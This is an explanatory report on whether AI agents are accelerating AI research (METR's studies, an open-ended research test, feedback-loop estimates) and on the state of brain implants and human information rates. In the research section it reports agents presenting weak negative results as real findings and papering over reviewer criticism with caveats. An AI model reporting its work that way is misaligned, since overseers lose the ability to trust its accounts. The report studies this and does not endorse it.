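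Code that experts have already improved is much harder to speed up. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold gain. The Decoder reports that six AI models, starting from a highly optimised record and allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but takes the low-hanging ones. If that is how AI research works, the first gains from automation will be the biggest. The evidence is mixed, however, since the company Prime Intellect has reported that agents in a large automated search beat the contest's human baseline.

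### Research without an answer to check

AI might make code run faster for years without being able to decide what is worth investigating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that ability directly. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for chips, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

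This design prevented the agent from looking up the answer and used graders who had spent months on exactly the same question. Ordinary conference reviewing is much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents began well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours both had given up their most ambitious aims. Each agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing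 in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Companies have also released stronger models since. But METR reported similar results in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

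In a more encouraging experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

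In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. A Claude model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

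Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than it seems, because great new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could get much more done with AI. But on the machine route AI has to work without people, and when Kirgis and colleagues left agents to work alone, the agents' results were not good enough to publish.

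### Whether progress has sped up

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether all this help was making Anthropic's models improve faster. The company gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

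In an overall estimate published on 5 November, METR found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

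This is more than Anthropic had reported. About six weeks earlier, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Opus estimate did not establish that the speed had doubled, and METR's range still allows for a smaller increase.

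The November result warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period METR used for comparison. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drove the speed-up might help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of AI models from the companies it evaluates, as Scripps News notes in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

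Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

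### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling in speed could come from a higher k or from r above 1, but progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips only if r were above 1. In September, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to determine whether AI research has passed that threshold. They multiplied three quantities whose product passes 1 exactly when the loop becomes self-sustaining.

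They estimated the first from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so 1 per cent more effort went with about 1 per cent more efficiency, which gives a value of 1. For the second, the effect of efficiency on capability, they used 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point. There is almost no direct evidence for this, so they worked out what it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each new point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

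The paper's best guess at the actual figure is about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview later estimated that they were four times as productive, which the paper calls too high. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point. On these numbers, the feedback is about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

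Even the twelvefold gain claimed in the later polls may not clear that bar. The newer model presumably scores higher on the index, which raises the bar, and METR's objections to the polls also apply here. The first quantity may also be out of date. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

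However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the researchers who estimated it think the return is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In METR's July note, two of the nine authors called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November study also found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though METR changed its mind about this several times during the work and was not confident in the conclusion. The September estimate is therefore the best public reason to think that r is still below 1, but it is weak evidence and predates the evidence of a doubling.

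Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. To keep going, it needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, but such a system could still be poor at choosing research questions or working outside a computer. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring rapid advances in software and mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. It could also spread to other abilities, for example if a system trying to raise its benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns new skills from very few examples.

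## What brain implants can do now, and how fast they are improving

The closest link between a person and a computer today is an implant that reads the activity of neurons through electrodes. Nearly all the people who have one are severely paralyzed, and they use it to move a cursor or turn their attempts at speech into text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most successful cases. The participant has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He could still move his eyes and had slight movement in his neck, but only expert interpreters could understand his speech.

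### From a neuron to a word

A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse, or spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. When the man tries to speak, neurons fire in the part of his motor cortex that controls the mouth and throat, even though his muscles no longer respond properly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes there, on four small arrays. Each electrode is 1.5 millimetres long and picks up voltage changes from the cells closest to its tip. Wires carry the signals through the skull to computers on a cart.

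The computers measure the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. They filter out slow changes and count a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, set at 4.5 times the electrode's typical signal level. They also measure the overall power of the signal. Every fiftieth of a second, the decoder receives the spike count and signal power for each electrode, 512 numbers in all.

The decoder is a neural network that estimates, every 80 milliseconds, the probability that the man is trying to make each of the 39 sounds of American English. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Words appear on a screen as he speaks, and the final version of a sentence typically follows about 1.8 seconds after he stops. The decoder does not have to identify every sound correctly, because few English sentences fit most of the sounds.

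The man also uses the same electrodes to control a cursor. He imagines moving his hand, and another decoder turns the resulting brain activity into a direction and a speed. To click, he imagines a gesture such as squeezing his hand.

The researchers showed the man sentences, recorded his brain while he tried to say them, and trained the network to match the recordings to the sounds. They didn't have to work out what each neuron's firing means. The signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps adjusting the decoder in the background. Yudkowsky and Soares object that scientists do not know the brain's "data format" for thoughts and beliefs. Decoding speech and movement largely avoids that problem because researchers know what the person was trying to say or do and can train the decoder on it, which they can't do for an unspoken belief.

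The man used the system for more than 3,800 hours, on 364 of the 397 days after his carers could start it without a researcher present. He kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with 6 to 7 through an interpreter or with a head-controlled mouse.

When the researchers asked him to copy sentences from the screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. Ordinary conversation was harder, and he marked 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13 per cent and called 26 per cent mostly right, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. He counted even "cat" for "cats" as an error.

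His carers needed about 20 minutes each day to connect him, and the equipment was too bulky to take out of the house. The study also had only one participant. But it showed that electrodes that penetrate the brain could support daily use for so long, which had been in doubt. After 19 months, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes.

### Why writing into the brain is harder

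An implant can also send signals the other way by passing small pulses of current through its electrodes. The current makes nearby neurons fire, and the person may hear, see or feel something. This idea is older than the speech decoder. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*, a review of the field, traces the cochlear implant for deafness to work in the 1970s and says the device was changing patients' lives by the 1980s. Other researchers stimulated the visual cortex of blind people through grids of electrodes, and the patients learned to recognise simple objects.

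A cochlear implant can work with a modest number of electrodes because the inner ear arranges pitches in order along its length, and each electrode can represent a band of them. Most of the brain isn't laid out so simply. In the cortex, neighbouring neurons often do different jobs, but a pulse of current activates many of them together, along with fibres passing through the area.

Reading from the brain is easier than writing to it because a small sample of neurons is often enough. Many cells in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same movement, so a decoder can infer the intended direction of the hand from a tiny fraction of them. To write a detailed thought or image, a device would have to produce a meaningful pattern across many cells, and engineers would need to know which pattern to produce.

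Mistakes are also harder to find and correct when an implant stimulates the brain than when it records from it. A user who sees the wrong word on a screen can say so, and the correction becomes training data. If stimulation produces the wrong sensation, researchers usually have to rely on the person's description of it. They also have to limit the current, because too much can damage tissue or set off a seizure. The pulses can drown out the much weaker signals that the same implant records.

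Trial participants use implants from Neuralink, the company co-founded by Elon Musk, to control computers and, in a newer trial, to speak. The company is also planning a vision implant, Blindsight, which would stimulate the visual cortex. In September 2024 the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, gave Blindsight a designation that speeds up review, but by the end of October 2026 Neuralink had published no date for a human trial, according to Tesla Mag, a French site that follows Musk's companies. Musk has said the first version would give low-resolution vision, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) compares to early Atari graphics.

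### How researchers score a cursor

The usual test of cursor control is a grid of squares on a screen. One square lights up, the person moves the cursor to it and clicks, and another lights up. Researchers turn the result into bits per second with this formula:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. The formula comes from typing tests, in which one of the N keys deletes mistakes and the other N − 1 are for writing. Each wrong selection cancels a right one because a typist would have to press the delete key correctly to undo it.

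In a grid of 35 by 35, which has 1,225 squares, each correct selection is worth about 10.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of one less than the number of squares. Someone who makes 66 correct selections and 6 wrong ones in a minute has a net score of 60, or one a second, and so a rate of about 10.3 bits per second. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) gives a similar rate, 10 bits per second, for the company's own engineers using a mouse.

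The logarithm makes large grids less valuable than they look. A grid of 36 squares is worth about 5.1 bits a selection, half as much as one with 34 times as many squares. But small squares are harder to hit, and the best grid depends on the method of control. Card and colleagues tested their participant with his implant and with a camera that tracked his eyes:

| Grid | Cursor controlled by the implant | Cursor controlled by gaze |
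|---|---|---|
| 196 small squares | 2.90 bits per second | 0.80 bits per second |
| 36 larger squares | 1.67 bits per second | 2.59 bits per second |

He selected small squares more than three times as fast with the implant as with his eyes, but large squares more slowly. Anyone comparing two devices by bit rate therefore needs to know which grid each person used. A rate of 2.90 bits per second on the small squares means one net correct selection about every 2.6 seconds.

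The formula also can't be applied directly to speech. If every word in a vocabulary of 125,000 were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and 56 words a minute would be nearly 16 bits per second. Real sentences are much more predictable than that, so the true rate is far lower. Some of the text on the screen also comes from the language model.

### Neuralink's own figures

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and needs no wires through the skin. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads into the brain, carrying about 1,000 electrodes in all. On 28 January 2026 the company published a progress report, "Two Years of Telepathy", named after its product for controlling computers. As Tesla Mag reports them, these are the company's main figures:

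- It had 21 participants worldwide.
- Several participants reached the range of 8 to 10 bits per second that it gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. One, named Nick, passed 10 in his first week.
- Participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, with a letter assigned to each of the ten fingers.
- It had recorded no serious adverse event related to the device.

All of these results come from Neuralink, and the speeds describe its best performers, so the report does not establish what a typical participant can do. In its speech trial, VOICE, the company is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation. The figure of 40 words a minute is below the 56 that Card and colleagues' participant averaged with a quarter as many electrodes. In September 2026 a VOICE participant spoke to his wife in a reconstruction of his own voice, but Myle notes in *Neuralink's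 Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session in early 2024, which the company called a world record for controlling a cursor with an implant. Within weeks, some of the electrode threads had pulled out of his brain. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. The company's chart shows his daily best falling to around 2 bits per second.

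Neuralink recovered the loss through software. It made the recording method more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons and improved the decoder, and Arbaugh later reached 8.0 bits per second. With roughly 150 working electrodes and better software, the implant outperformed what it had done on his first day, so the number of electrodes is a poor guide to what a person can do with them.

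RTTNews' *Neuralink Knew About Chip Malfunction For Years But Went Ahead With Surgery* repeats an allegation, reported by Reuters, that Neuralink had long known the threads tended to retract. For the second participant, surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's later *PRIME Study Progress Update* said none of this person's threads had retracted. The January 2026 report says the signal improved after the company's fixes in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh.

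The safety claim is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. If 13 per cent of people with the implant eventually had a serious adverse event, a group of 21 would have about a one in twenty chance of having none. Neuralink had implanted only three people by the end of 2024, so most of the 21 had lived with the device for about a year or less. The claim also depends on what the company counts as a serious adverse event. Losing most of the electrodes does not injure the brain, but it can take away an ability that a person has come to rely on.

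### What the LINK trial permits

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to begin LINK, which it called the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. By then it had more than 30 participants in its earlier studies. Those studies mainly test whether a device is safe enough and works well enough to develop further, while a pivotal trial is meant to produce the main evidence for an application to sell it.

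The permission lets Neuralink implant the device in eligible trial participants, but not sell it. A successful trial would not automatically change that, as Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink would still have to apply for premarket approval, the FDA's procedure for the riskiest devices. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) cites an American government commission's estimate that this review could take 12 to 18 months.

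Neuralink's LINK trial will recruit adults in the United States who are severely paralysed by ALS. They must have little or no hand movement and a reliable carer. Each person's participation should last about 24 months, but Neuralink has not said how many people it will recruit or when the trial will end. The trial will test whether participants can control digital devices, whether this makes them more independent in daily life, and whether the system stays safe and reliable. Healthy people cannot join, and the trial will not test whether an implant improves thinking.

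### Closer to the neurons or safer to implant

Other developers have put their electrodes in different places. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex can detect individual spikes, but they pierce brain tissue. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex don't pierce the tissue, and they pick up the blended activity of many more cells. Electrodes inside a vein can be implanted without opening the skull, but the vein wall separates them from the brain.

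Surface implants have lasted well. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a person with ALS who used six spoken commands to control a computer for three months without recalibrating the decoder. Another patient used an implant at home for about seven years. Surface electrodes can also support much faster speech. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used 253 electrodes to reach a median of 78 words a minute, but the system had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words and got about a quarter of the words wrong.

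Precision Neuroscience makes a surface implant, a thin flexible film with 1,024 electrodes. The FDA cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days of recording, monitoring and stimulation. Thirty days is long enough to map the brain around the time of surgery, but far too short for a device someone would use every day for years.

Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Doctors push it up through a vein in the neck until it lies beside the motor cortex. In a small Australian trial, four people with paralysis had the implant for a year, and no device-related event caused death or lasting disability. They used it for simple commands such as clicks, which convey much less information than continuous cursor control or speech.

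Paradromics has taken the opposite approach, using electrodes that penetrate the cortex to carry as much data as possible. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times the first results reported for Neuralink. The figure comes from SONIC, a benchmark Paradromics designed itself, and is not comparable to a score from the cursor test, because a device may be able to carry 200 bits per second out of a brain without any person being able to make deliberate choices that quickly. In October 2026 Paradromics also reported more than four years of stable recording from two sheep.

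Nobody can yet say which of these designs is best. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence on all three positions and found reports of wounds that healed badly, neurological complications, blocked or narrowed veins, and devices that changed over time. The studies were small, some shared patients, and long-term follow-up was incomplete. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any of the designs as generally safe. Tu's proposed safety record would include the loss of functions participants depend on, which Neuralink's headline claim leaves out.

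### Designs without ordinary electrodes

Several companies think electrodes will never reach enough neurons and are trying other methods, all of them unproven in people. These methods matter for the human-machine route because few healthy people would agree to brain surgery for a device only slightly better than a computer mouse.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons, and to carry information in and out of the brain with ultrasound. Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain, though the skull absorbs and scatters much of it. Existing ultrasound methods mostly detect changes in blood flow, which come a second or more after neurons fire. A faster system would need molecules that get into the right cells, respond almost at once when a neuron fires, and produce a change that ultrasound can detect from outside. The molecules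 would also have to be safe to leave in the brain, or easy to remove.

Subsense is developing nanoparticles that a person would take in through the nose. The particles would travel to the brain, where equipment outside the head would use them to read and stimulate neural activity. This would avoid surgery, but the company has to show that enough particles reach the right places and stay there, and that a signal from such a small object can get back through the skull.

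Science Corporation proposes growing new neurons on a device that surgeons would place on the brain. The grafted cells would send out fibres and connect with the patient's own neurons, so the device would only have to communicate with the cells it carries. If this worked, it could make sending information into the brain easier, because the brain would receive signals through ordinary connections between neurons and could learn to use them. The company has tried the idea in mice. In people, the grafted cells would have to survive for years without the immune system rejecting them, and nobody knows how well the brain would make sense of their signals.

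### How fast neural recording is growing

The best-known measure of progress in reading the brain is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades, which is growth of roughly 10 per cent a year and about 140-fold overall. They compared this growth to Moore's law, although the number of components on a chip doubled several times as fast.

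Later work has changed the estimated doubling time only slightly. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gives the original figure as 7.4 years and Stevenson's later revision as 6, which raises the growth rate from about 10 to 12 per cent a year. The post discusses whether progress itself is speeding up, as some people have argued for computing over the past century. The change from 7.4 years to 6 is too small to settle that, since a few unusually large experiments could produce it. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) still gives a doubling time of roughly seven years and describes today's very large recordings as the kind of development the 2011 paper predicted.

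This trend covers electrodes, but microscopes can record far more neurons in suitable animals. By 2013 electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once, while a microscope could record about 100,000 in a young zebrafish, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. However, the microscope took 1.25 seconds to capture each complete image, over a thousand times as long as a spike lasts. The fish also had to have fluorescent molecules in its neurons, and its body is almost transparent, whereas a human skull lets through much less light.

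If the number of neurons recorded doubled every seven years from 250 in 2013, it would reach about 900 in 2026, close to the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. The comparison is rough because one electrode may pick up several neurons or none. Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000, which would take 11 years at the historical rate. In January 2026, Musk said that a device with three times the capability would be ready later in the year. At the end of October, Tesla Mag still listed the extra electrodes among the company's plans.

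Cursor control has improved faster than the number of neurons recorded. Neuralink's best reported rate rose from 4.6 bits per second in early 2024 to more than 10 two years later, without a matching increase in electrodes. Much of the gain came from better decoders, which benefit from the same advances in machine learning as AI. Card and colleagues, for example, switched their speech decoder to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In October 2026 Neuralink said it was training its decoders on 50,000 hours of brain recordings.

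It is unclear how long better software can make up for slow growth in recording. Participants now roughly match people using a mouse, so further gains would have to go beyond what hands normally do. Musk predicted on 30 October that Telepathy would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years, but Neuralink has published no figure or date. Even Vinge's modest early example of a useful link, at 100 bits per second, is about ten times as fast as Neuralink's best reported cursor control.

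### Whether an implant has made anyone more intelligent

No published trial has shown that a brain implant raises a healthy person's intellectual ability. The trials of speech and cursor control recruit people who have lost the use of their bodies and measure how much of it they regain. The implants can still make a great difference to intellectual work. One Neuralink participant, a medical student called Sebastian, uses his for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate research papers, though it gives him back only the computer access that his fellow students already have.

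Researchers have also tried to improve memory and attention in healthy volunteers by passing weak currents through the scalp, with small and inconsistent effects. The closest evidence from implants comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In some experiments, carefully timed stimulation helped these patients remember words or pictures. But many people with this kind of epilepsy have memory problems, so the stimulation may have compensated for a fault that a healthy brain doesn't have.

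## Whether a faster link to a computer would make a person superhuman

Neuralink's trials are for people with paralysis, but Elon Musk has described the company's long-term goal as a high-bandwidth link to the brain that would make people "symbiotic with AI" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Bandwidth is the amount of information a link can carry each second. Musk thinks communicating through the fingers is "just too slow" and that a faster link could let people keep pace with AI.

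The argument for a faster link assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak. If they don't, the link would have little extra to carry. In 1993 Vinge estimated that a link of 100 bits per second would help patients and that a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He expected the slower link to work even if surgeons did not choose the target neurons precisely, because people are good at learning. But he did not ask how much of the faster link's capacity a person could use.

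### How Zheng and Meister arrive at 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements of human performance from most of the past century and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. They base this rate on the number of different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits per second is like choosing one of about 1,000 equally likely options every second.

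An advanced typist copies English at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

Perhaps the typist's fingers are holding back a faster mind. To check, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which people take information in before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and one record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Memory contests allow the same calculation:

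| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Rubik's Cube competitors spend about as long studying the cube as solving it. If their hands were the bottleneck, studying should take much less time than solving. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. Competitors have to memorise the cube and plan their moves as well as perceive it, but memorising and planning are forms of thinking, and Musk's argument depends on thinking being fast.

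The senses collect information much faster than people act on it. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Using a round figure of a billion, Zheng and Meister calculate that people act on about one bit in every 100 million that their senses collect.

Much of the reduction happens early. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry 100 million bits per second or less, based on a million fibres that each fire up to 50 times a second and carry 2 bits per spike. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives about a million bits per second, the same as Vinge's figure. On either estimate, the eye already sends the brain far more information than a person can act on.

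Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that one's inner life is much richer than what one can express. A person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once, but can only have them one at a time.

### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for object recognition. The estimates depend partly on the method of counting, since the paper gives about 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. "Tens of bits per second" would be a safer summary, though even 50 is far below the million Vinge had in mind.

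Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told the *New York Times* that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate" (Zimmer, 2024). In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

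A calculation in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics, gives an idea of how much the body's movements could add. Angle takes 14 groups of joints, allows each only ten positions, and updates them ten times a second. Each group then needs 3.3 bits per update, for a total of about 465 bits per second. That total is too high for those 14 groups, because joints move together and a body's next position is usually easy to predict from its last one. But it also leaves out most of the body's possible movements.

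Neither objection gives Musk's claim much support. Sauerbrei called the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and Angle largely accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits per second for decisions. Proving a theorem is a conscious task, and the signals that keep a researcher upright in her chair don't help with it.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, identifies a more important gap. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles. Today's implants have not settled this either, because they mostly decode attempted movements and speech.

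Jiang doubts that such a stream could be many times faster than behaviour. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have kept nearly the same timing, perhaps because brains have to stay in step with muscles, which work at similar speeds across species. Jiang presents this as an intuition from evolution, which is much weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

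### What the limit would mean for implants

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he could just use a telephone. If speech is counted the same way as typing, the 56 words a minute that Card and colleagues' participant averaged is less than 5 bits per second, and Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute would be about 12. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, suspects that engineering may never get around the limit. A person who used an implant to make correct, deliberate choices at several hundred bits per second would prove him wrong.

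Zheng and Meister also doubt that most patients need a fast link. Companies put electrodes in the eyes of people whose light-sensitive cells had died, but after decades of work all the patients were still legally blind. Zheng and Meister would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud. Paralysed people who can speak could dictate text, or control a robotic exoskeleton with a few words.

Angle replies that reading about the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it, and that people who cannot move want to control their own limbs. His company would benefit from demand for high-bandwidth links, but his account of what patients might want is reasonable. He also argues that a device may have to record a lot of data to extract a little. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few bytes. Jiang makes the same point about decoding the brain.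 More electrodes can therefore make an implant more accurate and reliable, even if its user can make only a few choices a second.

### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce a superhuman mind. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, one of his reasons was the health risk of surgery, which can cause bleeding or infection.

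A Singularity would not require many people to risk implant surgery. A handful of volunteers could include the first person who, when joined to a computer, does better research than the best unaided people. Safer devices would make volunteers easier to find. The risk would still slow the work, because each new implant design needs operations and months of follow-up.

Bostrom also argued that an implant would have trouble competing with the ways people already get information in and out of their brains. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about screens, and on the If Anyone Builds It website they add that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are also hard to beat.

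One advantage of an implant over a keyboard is that it can detect things the user has not chosen to communicate. Jiang lists fatigue, shifts of attention and the brain's response to errors among the signals a high-bandwidth implant might read. A computer could use them to slow down an explanation when the user was tired, or to mark a step in a proof that seemed to trouble her. She would not have to use any of her 10 bits per second to ask for help.

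However, these signals do not always match what a person decides to say or do. The brain may prepare several words before the person settles on one, or an action that the person then cancels. Jiang therefore expects users to have to confirm what they mean, and they can only do that as fast as they can make a deliberate choice.

Bostrom's third reason was that the brain probably has other bottlenecks, so a faster link would not make the rest of it faster. Zheng and Meister's estimate supports this. But some improvements might need hardly any information. Coffee, for example, makes people more alert without sending the brain any. A device that once a second either sent the brain a pulse or did not would send at most 1 bit per second, but its pulses could make a large difference if they came at the right moments to help store a memory or restore attention.

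Memory may be the more promising of the two. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They put the capacity of the brain's connections at up to 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much, though they call this a vast overestimate. If even a small part of that capacity is usable, lack of space is not why people forget, and a device could help them remember more without adding storage. But the evidence so far comes mainly from patients with epilepsy, and a better memory alone would not make someone a better researcher than anyone alive.

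The summary also gives an objection to the idea of downloading thoughts directly from one brain into another. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so a pattern copied from one would mean little in another. Software might learn to translate, but researchers train a speech decoder against known correct answers, and they would have none for a private concept. The user could instead learn what the device's signals meant, but that would take practice, like learning a new language. Ordinary language is already a shared format for concepts, although a slow one.

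### Loading knowledge and skills

Musk's argument is mainly about getting information out of the brain. Others hope to put knowledge and skills directly into it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an implant would have to fit new knowledge into what the person already believes and can do.

Jiang explains why copying a physical skill from one person to another would be hard. A skilled pianist relies on finger control, hearing, touch and years of correcting mistakes. A pattern of brain activity copied from her would have to suit the new player's hands, muscles, senses and past experience. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, for example by giving better feedback, but does not expect it to replace practice.

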